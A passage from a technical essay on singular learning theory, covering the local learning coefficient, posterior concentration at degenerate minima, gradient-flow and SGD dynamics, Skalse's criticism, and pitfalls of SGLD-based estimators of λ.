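Let t be the position along W₀ and v the displacement perpendicular to it, in c directions. Near W₀, K is close to ½vᵀG(t)v, where G(t) is the Hessian in the perpendicular directions. Integrating over v gives

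φ(t) · (2π/n)^(c/2) / √det G(t).

The power of n is the same at every t, so as n grows, the posterior density along the manifold tends to the prior divided by √det G(t), up to normalisation. Dividing by √det G(t) gives more weight to points with lower curvature perpendicular to the manifold.

Hwang (1980), in *Laplace's Method Revisited*, studied such limits for a fixed prior and a general energy function in place of K. If the minima form a union of smooth compact manifolds and the energy meets some smoothness conditions, Hwang's expression for the limit includes only the manifolds of highest dimension. This agrees with λ = c/2 at Morse–Bott points, because the manifolds of highest dimension have the smallest codimension c and therefore the smallest λ. *Superquantile-Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization* (2025) states the determinant formula for a compact manifold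 of minima and a flat prior.

For the model y = abx with true slope 1, W₀ is the curve ab = 1, and the perpendicular curvature at (a, b) is proportional to a² + b². With a flat prior on a bounded region, the limiting posterior density per unit length of the curve is proportional to 1/√(a² + b²), the inverse square root of the curvature. A small change in log a covers a length of √(a² + b²) times that change, so the two factors cancel. The limiting posterior is therefore uniform in log a, and the stretch from a = 1 to a = 2 has the same weight as the stretch from a = 2 to a = 4.

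The density diverges where det G falls to zero, as at the centre of the cross. Integrating the density along the cross gives the logarithm already found from the areas. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, the density along the line w₁ = 0 is proportional to 1/w₂². Its integral diverges as a power, and λ drops at the origin.

### How slowly a higher multiplicity takes effect

An exact calculation for the cross shows that one extra unit of m has a much weaker effect in practice than the size of log n suggests. At n = 10⁴, log n is 9.2, which would make the extra unit worth almost as much as a gap of ¼ in λ.

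Take a flat prior on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, with posterior density proportional to exp(−n·w₁²w₂²). If two numbers are uniform on [0, 1], their product s has density −log s. The normaliser is therefore

4 ∫₀¹ (−log s)·exp(−ns²) ds ≈ √(π/n)·(log n + 1.96),

where 1.96 is Euler's constant plus 2 log 2.

For a smaller box in which both weights lie between −r and r, rescaling the weights by r replaces n by nr⁴ and multiplies the area by r². The integral over the box is then √(π/n)·(log n + 4 log r + 1.96). The share of posterior mass outside the box is the difference divided by the whole:

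4 log(1/r) / (log n + 1.96).

With r = 0.1, this share is about 58% at n = 10⁶ and 31% at n = 10¹², and it falls to 10% only when n reaches about 10³⁹. The posterior concentrates at the crossing as n → ∞, but at any realistic sample size much of its mass lies far from the crossing, along the arms.

A difference in λ concentrates the posterior much faster as n grows. For w₁²w₂⁴ on the same square, the half where |w₂| > ½ includes minima only from the line w₁ = 0, where λ = ½, and none from the line w₂ = 0, where λ = ¼. That half holds about 1.6% of the posterior at n = 10⁶ and 0.05% at n = 10¹².

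### What random data change

These calculations use the population loss. Wang and Murfet call the resulting distribution the annealed posterior, to distinguish it from the posterior for an actual data set. Watanabe's theorem covers actual data, but it leaves a random factor that stays of constant order as n grows.

We can write this factor out for the model behind the cross. Suppose the inputs have mean square 1 and the noise has variance ½, so that the annealed posterior is exp(−n·w₁²w₂²). With real data, the exponent becomes −ns² + √(2n)·z·s, where s = w₁w₂ and z depends on the sample and is approximately standard normal. The minima of the training loss then move from the cross to a nearby hyperbola. In the formula for the share outside the box, only the constant 1.96 changes. At n = 10⁶ and r = 0.1, the share is about 58% if z = 0, 62% if z = 1 and 68% if z = 2.

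Random data can have a larger effect along a manifold of tied points. At position t, the noise multiplies the limiting density by exp(½q(t)), where q(t) measures how much of the noise the model can fit with small changes around t. For y = abx, this factor is the same everywhere on the curve because the same changes in slope are possible at every point.

The effect of noise on the posterior varies along the line of zero-output tanh units, where the incoming weight b₂ is free. Each value of b₂ lets the network fit the noise with a different function, tanh(b₂x). The extra fit comes from the part of this function that the needed unit can't reproduce. If that part's correlation with the noise is two standard deviations from zero at one value of b₂ and exactly zero at another, the first value gains a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 in posterior density over the second. This is comparable to the factor of 10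 that a gap of ¼ in λ gives at n = 10⁴. Hwang's theorem holds for a fixed energy function and does not remove this randomness.

### Gradient flow remembers its starting point

Gradient descent with very small steps follows gradient flow, in which the weights move at a velocity of minus the gradient. For K = w₁²w₂²,

dw₁/dt = −2w₁w₂² and dw₂/dt = −2w₁²w₂.

Both w₁² and w₂² therefore fall at the rate 4w₁²w₂², and the difference w₁² − w₂² stays constant. A flow that starts at (1, 0.6) has a difference of 0.64, so it ends at (0.8, 0). A flow reaches the origin only if it starts on the diagonals |w₁| = |w₂|, which have zero area.

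The extra volume around the crossing does not attract the flow. If the starting point is uniform on the square, the flow ends within 0.1 of the origin with probability 3.5%, whereas the annealed posterior at n = 10⁶ puts 42% of its mass in the box of half-width 0.1 around the origin. The 3.5% depends on how we choose the starting point, but not on n. If both weights start below 0.1 in absolute value, the flow always ends within 0.1 of the origin.

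Linear networks obey a matrix version of the same law. For any loss that depends only on the product of the weight matrices, gradient flow conserves

W_(l+1)ᵀW_(l+1) − W_lW_lᵀ

for each pair of neighbouring layers. To prove this, let G_l be the gradient with respect to W_l. The chain rule gives W_(l+1)ᵀG_(l+1) = G_lW_lᵀ, so both terms of the difference change at the same rate. A network is balanced if all these differences are zero, and Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, note that gradient flow preserves balance.

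### Which stratum the flow reaches in a linear network

With one hidden layer, the conserved matrix is D = BᵀB − AAᵀ. When the target is zero, D determines the final ranks of A and B, and therefore λ.

The flow always ends at a zero-loss point in this case, because the weights cannot grow and every point with zero gradient has BA = 0. At the end, BᵀB and AAᵀ have no negative eigenvalues and their product is zero. Their difference is D, so BᵀB is the positive part of D and AAᵀ is the negative part. The rank of B is therefore the number of positive eigenvalues of D, and the rank of A is the number of negative ones.

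In the 2×2×2 network with target zero, the flow therefore ends at a point with λ = 3/2 if D has one eigenvalue of each sign. If both eigenvalues have the same sign, it ends at a point where one matrix is zero, the other is invertible, and λ = 2. If the eight weights start as independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance, the eigenvalues of D have opposite signs with probability π/4, or about 79%, so about 21% of runs end at a point with λ = 2. The posterior weight of these points falls as n^(−½) relative to that of the more degenerate points with λ = 3/2.

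For any target, gradient flow from an exactly balanced start ends at one of the most degenerate points, if it reaches zero loss. There BᵀB equals AAᵀ, so B sends no nonzero vector in the image of A to zero, and both matrices have the same rank as the target. λ is smallest at these equal-rank points. A typical small random start is only approximately balanced, so the flow ends near an equal-rank point but not exactly at one. Gradient flow and the posterior favour similar points here, but the flow does so because the starting weights are small, not because of the volume around the end point.

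### Noise can drive units together or to zero

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) calculates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise that breaks the conservation law. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, calculated the effect for the product ab of two weights when every step adds fresh noise to the labels. In their continuous-time approximation, a² − b² shrinks exponentially, halving about every 0.69/(η²σ²) steps, where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the label noise. For η = 0.01 and σ = 1, that is about 6,900 steps.

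The paper's main subject is a more general effect of noise near invariant sets, which SGD can't leave once it is exactly on them. Two kinds occur in most networks:

- A unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, and its activation function is zero at zero.
- Two units in one layer have the same incoming weights, the same bias and the same outgoing weights.

In both cases the gradient noise perpendicular to the set vanishes on the set and grows with the distance θ from it. Such noise pulls θ towards zero even if the noise averages to zero. Suppose each step multiplies θ by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. One step of each kind multiplies θ by 0.99, so θ typically shrinks. In the continuous version, the gradient makes θ grow at rate μ, and the noise has strength κ relative to θ. The average growth rate of log θ is then μ − κ²/2, so the set attracts the weights if μ <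 κ²/2.

This can happen even if leaving the set would lower the loss. In a two-layer linear network, under several assumptions about the noise and the initial weights, Chen and colleagues found that a singular value s of the data collapses to zero when s < ησ²/2. The network does not learn that part of the target while the noise stays this strong. A Bayesian posterior would instead move to the better fit as n grows.

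To look for collapse in practice, Chen and colleagues trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 on the CIFAR-10 data set and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They removed units whose incoming and outgoing weights were below 10% of the largest norm in the layer. They then counted two units as identical if their weights differed by less than 10% of their norms.

After 10⁵ steps for VGG-16 and 10⁶ for ResNet-18, several layers contained large groups of nearly identical units. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent units, but batch size had no such simple effect. Chen and colleagues also varied how long they trained at a learning rate of 0.1 before lowering it to 0.01. Longer training at the high rate left fewer independent units and gave higher final test accuracy, although training loss and test accuracy had already levelled off by 10⁴ steps. The results are averages over eight runs.

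These experiments do not isolate the effect of gradient noise. They all used weight decay of 0.0005, which shrinks weights and could itself make units vanish or become more alike. The learning rate also affects how far the network moves in a given number of steps.

Duplicate neurons can also persist without any attraction. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (2026) bounds the time SGD needs to separate two nearly identical neurons, using the total probability of sampling an input that distinguishes them. If such inputs are rare, the neurons can stay together for a very long time. *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2025) proves that inactive units stay inactive throughout training because the relevant gradients are exactly zero. A dead ReLU unit adds nothing to λ, but training keeps it dead because of these zero gradients,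 not because the surrounding volume is large.

Collapse does not always lead to the smallest λ. In a tanh network with one output and three or more inputs, a duplicate unit with nonzero outgoing weights adds more to λ than a spare unit with all weights zero, so noise that favours duplicates favours the less degenerate of the two arrangements.

### Does SGD sample from a posterior?

SGD would approximately sample from a Bayesian posterior if the minimum were nondegenerate and the gradient noise were Gaussian with the same strength in every direction and at every point. Corlouer and colleagues cite this as a known result and explain that it does not carry over to neural networks, because their minima are degenerate and the noise depends on the weights.

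Their own analysis covers deep linear networks whose layers are balanced and aligned with the target. Without label noise, the gradient noise vanishes at every zero-loss point, so SGD stops at whichever one it reaches. The distribution of each learned singular value is then concentrated at a single point, as it is under gradient flow. With label noise, the distribution is approximately normal around the true value.

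In simulations, the network learned the singular values from largest to smallest, and noise changed the speed of learning but not this order. This need not conflict with the collapse of weak singular values, which happens only when the noise exceeds a threshold. Corlouer and colleagues describe the function that the network learns, but they assume balanced weights, so their stationary distribution does not show which of the function's many factorisations SGD would favour.

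The simplest case is a model with two weights whose minima form the curve ab = 1. λ and m are the same at every point of the curve, and the annealed posterior with a flat prior is uniform in log a. But SGD with label noise shrinks a² − b² to zero, so it drifts towards the balanced points (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Lowering the learning rate slows the drift but does not make the distribution uniform, so SGD does not sample from this posterior.

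The best-known possible example of a preference for small λ in practice is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises only after much more training. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) studies grokking in one-hidden-layer networks learning addition modulo a prime p. The memorising and generalising solutions agree on the training examples but not on other inputs, so λ here describes the loss on the training set.

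In their main experiment, p was 53 and the network had 1,024 hidden units. They estimated λ during training and averaged over 100 random seeds. The estimate rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy increased, while training accuracy hardly changed. The trace of the Hessian, a more traditional measure of curvature, also peaked and fell. After the network generalised, the trace rose again, while the estimate of λ kept falling and then levelled off.

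Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the two kinds of solution, but these do not by themselves predict the drop. With H hidden units, their upper bound for memorisation is pH/2, and their value for a generic generalising solution is H(3p − 1)/2. For p = 53 and H = 1,024, the memorisation bound is 27,136 and the generalisation value is 80,896, about three times as large. The two are not directly comparable, because the memorisation formula treats the incoming weights as frozen while the generalisation formula lets all the weights vary. Cullen and colleagues note that the generalisation value falls if the trained network effectively uses fewer units. To fall below the memorisation bound, the network would have to use at most 343 of the 1,024.

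The experiment also used weight decay, which could make the network generalise even if training had no preference for regions of larger volume. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that a full theoretical link between the posterior and SGD remains open. Their curves show that λ falls when the network generalises, but not that the lower λ causes it to generalise.

To test the link, Wang and Murfet trained transformers to classify bracket sequences, a task on which two algorithms fit the training data perfectly. One checks whether the brackets are properly nested, and the other only counts them. They estimated how each training example affects λ for the two algorithms, then changed the training data to raise λ for one of them. After retraining on the changed data, the proportion of networks that learned each algorithm shifted as expected from the posterior.

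This is stronger evidence than a correlation during training. But the new data also change the gradients from the first step, so λ may not be what causes the shift. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between SGD and the posterior a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

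## What does it mean when two parameters compute the same function but have different coefficients?

The bracket-sequence transformers behave differently on new inputs, but two parameters of one network can have different coefficients even when they give the same output on every input. In the two-unit tanh network, λ is 5/4 when the spare unit duplicates the needed one and 3/2 when it has zero output. Symmetries of the network can't produce this difference, because parameters related by a symmetry have the same λ.

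### Symmetries preserve λ and m

Let g be a smooth map with a smooth inverse that takes a neighbourhood of one zero-loss point, w_A, to a neighbourhood of another, w_B, with g(w_A) = w_B and K(g(w)) = K(w) throughout. Let B be a small ball around w_A. Since g preserves K, it maps the part of B where K < ε exactly onto the part of g(B) where K < ε. It changes volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants on B, so the two low-loss volumes shrink at the same rate as ε → 0. The set g(B) need not be a ball, but it contains a ball around w_B and lies inside a larger one, which is still small if B is. The volume law at w_B holds for both balls, so w_A and w_B have the same λ and m.

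Reordering hidden units permutes the coordinates, and flipping the signs of a tanh unit's weights reflects them, so neither changes volumes. If we multiply a ReLU unit's N incoming weights and its bias by α > 0 and divide its M outgoing weights by α, the function stays the same but volumes are multiplied by α^(N+1−M). This factor does not depend on ε, so λ and m stay the same.

If λ or m differs between two points, then no map of this kind links them. Two points can therefore have different coefficients even when they are joined by a path along which the function stays constant. For example, if the spare tanh unit's outgoing weight is zero, we can change its incoming weight to match the needed unit's without affecting the network's output, but λ drops from 3/2 to 5/4 when the two weights become equal. This change does not preserve the loss at nearby parameters where the outgoing weight is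 nonzero.

Two parameters can have equal coefficients without being related by a symmetry. In the 2×2×2 linear network with target zero, the all-zero point and generic points of the largest component all have λ = 3/2 and m = 1. But the Hessian has rank 0 at the all-zero point and rank 3 at the generic points, and a loss-preserving map between them would have to preserve that rank.

### Rescaling changes flatness

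Measures of flatness based on the size of the Hessian do not have this invariance. Furman and Lau credit this criticism to Dinh and colleagues, who showed in 2017 that rescaling a ReLU network can change several such measures without changing the network's function.

Two parameters can compute the same function and have the same local learning coefficient λ, yet differ in sharpness. For a single ReLU unit, b·max(0, ax), with a and b positive and a true slope of 1 for positive x, the minima form the curve ab = 1, as in the model y = abx. Everywhere on this curve, λ = ½ and the curvature is proportional to a² + b². This sum is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), so the second point is about fifty times as sharp.

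λ achieves this invariance by ignoring constants, and the constants can matter. In small discs of equal radius around the two points, the low-loss strip is about seven times narrower at (10, 0.1). A standard normal prior on each weight makes the prior density there smaller by a further factor of e⁴⁹. Ignoring other constants, a gap of ¼ in λ would outweigh that factor only at n ≈ 10⁸⁵.

Furman and Lau also tested whether sampled estimates of λ are invariant by rescaling two adjacent layers of small ReLU networks over eight orders of magnitude. The estimates stayed the same up to sampling error, but Furman and Lau had to adjust the sampler's step size for each layer by hand to match the rescaling.

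### What the gap measures

A smaller λ means more low-loss volume at small enough tolerances, and fewer additional bits for each gain in accuracy. Reducing the tolerance from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ takes 13.3 halvings. At λ bits per halving, this requires 16.6 more bits near the duplicated tanh unit and 19.9 more near the zero-output unit. These figures assume the most efficient code for the low-loss region. They do not give the loss from rounding every weight to the same number of decimal places.

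The difference in coefficients also gives the neighbourhood of the parameter with the duplicated unit more posterior weight in large samples. With their parameters held fixed, though, the two networks give identical outputs and so have the same test loss on any data set.

The two parameters lead to different predictions only if we predict with their neighbourhoods instead of the points themselves. If we restrict the posterior to a small neighbourhood and average the predictions over it, the expected excess loss is about λ/n, where λ is the smallest coefficient in the neighbourhood and n is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, that is 0.00125 around the duplicated unit and 0.0015 around the zero-output unit. If we instead draw one parameter at random from the restricted posterior, the expected excess loss is about (λ + ν)/n, where ν is the singular fluctuation, a second quantity from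 Watanabe's theory.

Two parameters with zero loss must agree on the inputs that the data distribution can produce, but they can differ on other inputs. Suppose the data lie between −1 and 1, and a network has a ReLU unit with activation max(0, x − 2) and outgoing weight 5. The unit outputs zero on all the data, so removing it leaves the population loss unchanged, even though it changes the network's output at x = 3 by 5.

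### Why a function has no λ of its own

The zero function has λ = ½ in the model y = wx but λ = 1/6 in y = w³x. The function y = x has λ = ½ in both models. The coefficient therefore depends on how the weights produce the function. It also depends on the input distribution, since a ReLU unit that is dead on bounded inputs can add ½ to λ if the inputs are Gaussian.

Taking the smallest λ among all the parameters that compute a function gives a single number for that function within an architecture. When the function is the truth, this number is Watanabe's coefficient for the whole model. It still depends on the architecture and the inputs, and it does not capture the differences between parameters.

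### Skalse's criticism

Whether λ measures complexity in a useful sense is disputed. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse argued that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise from limited data. The proposed explanation is that the posterior concentrates where λ is small, and that a small λ corresponds to a simple function. Skalse objected to the second claim, and called it a type error to attribute a low coefficient to a function without specifying the architecture.

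Skalse's counterexample is a model with 15 parameters that represents polynomials of degree four:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

The only training example is the point (1, 1), which the constant function 1 and the function x⁴ both fit. Skalse claimed that x⁴, the more complex solution, has the smallest local learning coefficient λ because the parameters can move in more directions without changing the function.

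The rules for sums and products contradict this claim. Suppose first that one of these polynomials is the true function and that the inputs take at least five values. K is then within constant factors of the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients, which involve separate parameters. Each coefficient contributes ½ to λ, whether or not its true value is zero, so λ = 5/2 for every polynomial. Only m varies, and its largest value is 11 for the constant 1, 10 for x, 9 for x², 8 for x³ and 7 for x⁴. The simplest of these functions therefore has the most degenerate parameters.

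If we use the loss on the single training example instead, λ is ½ and m is 1 at every solution, because changing θ₁ always changes f(1) to first order.

The general objection still holds, because a small change to the model produces the effect that Skalse wanted. Suppose the model is f(x) = c + (1 + s³)x⁴, again with inputs that determine both polynomial coefficients. The constant function 1, at c = 1 and s = −1, has λ = 1, while the function x⁴, at c = s = 0, has λ = ½ + 1/6 = ⅔. The definition of λ therefore allows a more complicated function to have the smaller learning coefficient.

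In reply, Daniel Murfet accepted that such models exist. He distinguished λ from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. On his account, λ is a property of the model and measures how much information it takes to refine parameters that are already almost correct. He thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, but agreed that it did not explain why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Skalse replied that the lack of this second explanation was exactly the criticism.

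Liam Carroll and Jesse Hoogland, who had both written introductions to the theory, defended a weaker link between λ and simplicity. Carroll called the polynomial model pathological and expected the two to correlate in practice. Hoogland argued that a neural network has more ways to change its weights without changing its function when that function is simple. For example, when two neighbouring linear pieces of a ReLU network line up, the boundary between them can move without changing the function.

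The tanh network supports Hoogland's argument. With two hidden units, a function that needs only one unit has a smallest λ of 5/4, while a function that needs both has λ = 2. But "simple" here means "needing few tanh units". When another commenter made a similar argument, Skalse objected that it assumes the network's inductive bias matches the problems we want to solve.

None of this affects the comparison of two parameters that compute the same function. Any complexity measure defined on functions gives them the same value, so any difference in their λ must come from how they implement the function.

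### Programs that give the same answers

*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) makes the clearest case for interpreting λ as a property of implementations, developing an idea from *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021). Murfet and Troiani start with a universal Turing machine, which runs any program written on its description tape. They replace each entry of the program with a probability distribution over possible entries, and the machine draws a new sample whenever it reads one. Ordinary programs become corners of a continuous parameter space, and nearby points describe the same programs with occasional read errors. Near a correct program, K is within constant factors of H, the squared probability of a wrong answer, averaged over inputs.

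For each possible misreading i, let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways a single such error during the run can make the answer for input x wrong. Murfet and Troiani show that half the second derivative of H with respect to wᵢ and wⱼ is the average of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x). The Hessian is therefore invertible only if the functions gᵢ are linearly independent, which requires each part of the code to affect the answers differently.

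One example is a program that detects the letter A in strings of A's and B's. It runs for two steps on the six strings of length one or two. The program has 30 parameters, but the Hessian has rank 4 because 24 of the 30 possible misreadings never cause a wrong answer on their own, and two combinations of the other six cancel.

These two combinations require negative error probabilities, so they point outside the parameter space, as Murfet and Troiani note. Inside the space, each of the six misreadings makes some answer wrong with a probability at least proportional to its own wᵢ. All six wᵢ must therefore be below a multiple of √ε, which gives λ ≥ 6/2 = 3, although half the Hessian rank is only 2. The other 24 parameters cause failures only in combination with another error, so they can be as large as ε^(1/4), which gives λ ≤ 3 + 24/4 = 9. If all 30 misreadings had independent effects, λ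 would be 15.

Two programs that give the same answers have equal losses, but Murfet and Troiani argue that the posterior can still distinguish between them because their local geometry differs. They show, for instance, that when a program corrects errors as it runs, many low-order terms in H vanish, which limits how large λ can be.

A small example confirms the argument, but also shows that the more robust program can have the larger λ. Suppose a machine stores one bit in three places and misreads the copies with probabilities w₁, w₂ and w₃. One program outputs the first copy, and another outputs the majority of the three. The first fails with probability w₁, so λ = ½. The second fails with probability about w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃, which is small enough when all three w's are below about ε^(1/4), so λ = ¾. A program that needed all three copies to be right would have λ = 3/2. A large-sample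 posterior favours the first program over the second, even though at an error rate of 1% per copy the first fails 1% of the time and the second only 0.03%.

It is harder to infer the implementation from λ. A dead tanh unit and a zero-output unit can both give λ = 3/2. Conversely, λ drops to 5/4 when a zero-output unit's incoming weight matches the needed unit's, even though the same unit still produces the output.

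*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* also found similar estimates of λ for different implementations in small trained networks. For the largest prime in the study, the networks had learned between four and seven separate circuits for the same task, but their estimates were within about 10% of one another.

### Do trained networks reach singular points?

A trained network has noisy weights and a finite training set, so it is unlikely to lie exactly on a crossing or to contain two identical units. The modular addition study describes exactly singular networks as idealised systems that never occur in practice.

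A 2018 theorem by Yaim Cooper makes the objection more precise for networks with smooth activations, one output and more weights than training examples. If the network is wide enough, the weights that fit all n examples exactly form a smooth manifold of dimension d − n, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the labels. By Sard's theorem, for almost every choice of labels, the n outputs have linearly independent gradients at every exact fit. With squared error, every such point is then a Morse–Bott point of the training loss, so the training loss has the same coefficient, n/2 with m = 1, at all of them.

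This does not contradict the earlier results, because λ describes the population loss. Labels generated by the true function are not generic. Suppose we fit the two-unit tanh network to three noiseless examples of a function that needs one unit. At a duplicated-unit solution, the three outputs have only two linearly independent gradients, so these labels are among the exceptions that Cooper's theorem excludes. Adding a small amount of noise to the labels takes them out of this excluded set. The exact fits then reproduce the noise too, and generally do not lie in W₀.

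Singular points affect the posterior even when no exact minimum of the training loss is singular. For example, noisy data turn the cross of minima into a smooth hyperbola, but a small box around the original crossing still holds a large share of the posterior at n = 10⁶.

The tolerance ε determines whether a nearby singularity matters. For example, K = x⁴ + 0.01x² has λ = ½ at zero, but when ε is well above 10⁻⁴, the quartic term dominates and the length of the interval where K < ε scales as ε^(1/4). A posterior from 100 examples therefore behaves as if λ were close to ¼, and one from a million examples as if it were ½. The exact coefficient at a point can be misleading because it may not reflect a singularity that matters at the current sample size, or may reflect one that matters only at much larger sample sizes.

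Dmitry Vaintrob raises a related concern in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. The asymptotic formula requires the singularity to be exact in the limit of infinite data, and the formula's error at finite sample sizes could be very large in models with many parameters. The deep linear network is an extreme case, because the formula's two leading terms give a sensible penalty for it only beyond n ≈ 10⁸¹.

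### Comparing two solutions fairly

For two solutions in one network, the results above suggest these rules:

- Keep the architecture, trainable weights, loss, input distribution and prior the same.
- Check that the losses are close enough. At n = 10⁶, a gap of ¼ in λ is worth about 3.5 units of log evidence, which a loss difference of only 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ would cancel.
- If the two solutions should compute the same function everywhere, compare their outputs on inputs outside the training distribution too.
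- Choose neighbourhoods that contain no point more degenerate than the one under study. Otherwise the result describes the neighbourhood.
- If λ is the same, compare m. If m is also the same, the prior and the curvature decide.
- State the sample size or tolerance. If a singular point is nearby, compare the low-loss volumes at that tolerance as well as the limiting exponents.
- Test claims about robustness, the algorithm or generalisation separately, because a lower λ does not establish any of them.

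## Can sampling-based estimators tell such points apart?

For most networks, nobody can calculate the local learning coefficient λ exactly to compare solutions. Lau and colleagues therefore proposed an estimator that needs only the training loss and a sampler.

### The estimator

The estimator measures how far the training loss rises when the weights wander around w*:

λ̂(w*) = nβ · (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*)).

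The average E is over a modified posterior with density proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The inverse temperature β is usually 1/log n, which weakens the influence of the data, so the weights range more widely than under the ordinary posterior. The second term is a Gaussian restraint that pulls the weights back towards w*. The weights have a standard deviation of 1/√γ in a direction where the loss is flat. With a million examples, β is about 0.072 and nβ about 72,400, so an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives λ̂ ≈ 72.

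The volume law explains why this works. Suppose we replace the training loss with the population loss, and the volume of the region where the excess loss K is below ε is cε^λ. Under a density proportional to exp(−nβK), K then has a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ.

For real data, Watanabe proved that the estimator is asymptotically unbiased when β is proportional to 1/log n. The theorem assumes a bounded neighbourhood, but the Gaussian restraint does not confine sampling to one. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the restrained estimator has the same limit under certain conditions on γ, which they do not specify.

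A fixed γ can't keep the estimate local at every point. The Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so with exact sampling and enough data, the most degenerate zero-loss points would dominate the average, however far they are from w*. If γ = 1 and a more degenerate point has a λ that is ¼ lower than at w*, this happens at nβ ≈ 3,000 for a distance of 2 and at nβ ≈ 7 × 10⁷ for a distance of 3, ignoring constants.

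### A neighbourhood that is small enough but not too small

The theory requires that no zero-loss point in the neighbourhood be more degenerate than w*. Near a crossing, a neighbourhood small enough to meet this condition may be too small to sample well.

For the loss (w₁w₂)², the point (δ, 0) lies at distance δ from the crossing at the origin, where m = 2. The neighbourhood's radius must be less than δ to exclude the origin. Near the chosen point, K is about δ²w₂², so w₂ has a standard deviation of 1/(δ√(2nβ)) under the density exp(−nβK). If the neighbourhood cuts w₂ off at one standard deviation, the expected estimate is 0.15 instead of 0.5. It rises to 0.39 with a cutoff at two standard deviations and 0.49 at three.

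Three standard deviations fit inside a radius of δ only if δ is at least (9/(2nβ))^(1/4), which is 0.15 at nβ = 10⁴. At that nβ, even a perfect sampler can't measure λ reliably at points much closer than 0.15 to the crossing. Halving this distance requires nβ to be sixteen times as large.

The Gaussian restraint needs still more distance. Keeping the origin three standard deviations away requires γ = 9/δ². But the restraint also limits w₂. In a direction where K = ½hv², the contribution to the estimate is

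½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

instead of ½. With h = 2δ² and nβ = 10⁴, the estimate at (δ, 0) reaches 0.45 only when δ is about 0.25. Closer in, a weak restraint lets the sampler reach the origin, and a strong one makes the estimate too low.

The distance shrinks even more slowly in the two-unit tanh network. Suppose the spare unit's outgoing weight a₂ is zero and its incoming weight differs from the needed unit's by δ. As a₂ moves away from zero and the needed unit adjusts, K grows only as a₂²δ⁴. By the same argument, the smallest usable δ falls as (nβ)^(−1/6), so nβ must be 64 times as large to halve it.

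### A logarithm can look like a smaller λ

At the origin of the cross, a neighbourhood of any size meets the condition, because no other zero-loss point is more degenerate. But the estimate there is too low even with perfect sampling and noiseless data.

On the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the integral Z of exp(−nβK) is proportional to (nβ)^(−1/2)·(log(nβ) + 1.96), as in the earlier calculation of posterior mass. The average of K is minus the derivative of log Z with respect to nβ, so the expected estimate is

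½ − 1/(log(nβ) + 1.96).

At nβ = 10⁴ the expected estimate at the origin is 0.41, although λ is ½ there, the same as on the axes. Someone who saw only the estimate might infer a lower λ, such as the 5/12 ≈ 0.417 at the tip of a cusp. The expected estimate rises to 0.44 at nβ = 10⁶ and 0.45 at 10⁸, and it reaches 0.49 only beyond 10⁴². For other losses, the expected estimate falls below λ by about (m − 1)/log(nβ) when nβ is large.

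Shrinking the square makes the estimate worse. If the weights range from −r to r, nβr⁴ replaces nβ in the calculation. At nβ = 10⁴, the expected estimate is 0.34 for r = 0.3 and 0.09 for r = 0.1.

Noise in the data adds an error of similar size. For the regression model whose minima form the cross, with the earlier noise variance of ½, noise lowers the estimate at a point on an axis by z²/(2 log n), where z is approximately standard normal. At nβ = 10⁴, n is about 117,000 and the average reduction is 0.04. A single estimate of 0.41 is therefore not enough to tell whether the point lies on an axis or at the crossing.

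### How SGLD goes wrong at degenerate minima

The calculations so far assume perfect sampling. In practice, Lau and colleagues use SGLD, which starts at w* and repeatedly changes the weights by

−(ε/2)·(nβg + γ(w − w*)) + √ε·η,

where g is the gradient on a minibatch, η is standard normal noise and ε is the step size.

If the step size ε is too large, the estimate is too high. Ignoring the restraint and minibatch noise, a direction where K = ½hv² contributes ½/(1 − εnβh/4) to the estimate in the long run. This is close to ½ for small steps but grows without bound as εnβh approaches 4.

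If ε is too small, the estimate is too low, because the excess loss starts at zero and the weights take time to spread out, longest in flat directions. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and nβ = 10⁴, the weights take about 10 steps to spread across the low-loss range of K = x², but about 10,000 for K = x⁸. A degenerate minimum can have both steep and flat directions, so a step size that is safe in the steep directions may be too small for the flat ones.

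Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that, without known values of λ, it is hard to tell whether a chain has converged, and tuning the sampler can take a lot of computation.

General convergence theorems do not apply here either. Hitchcock and Hoogland explain that the usual proofs assume a limit, typically linear, on how fast the gradient of the log posterior grows. They prove that the training loss of a linear network is, with probability one, a polynomial whose degree is twice the number of layers. With two or more layers, the gradient therefore grows faster than linearly and the assumption fails. They also cite a 2011 theorem by Hutzenthaler and colleagues which implies that a sampling chain with such a gradient diverges even if it uses full-batch gradients.

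A sampler can still be useful locally, as a one-dimensional example shows. For K = x⁴, the gradient part of a step multiplies x by 1 − 2εnβx², so x grows in size once |x| exceeds 1/√(εnβ). With the settings above, this threshold is about 3.2, while the low-loss region ends near 0.1. A random step could take the sampler past the threshold, but this is extraordinarily unlikely in any practical run. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider it an open problem to properly explain why local sampling works.

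### A benchmark with known coefficients

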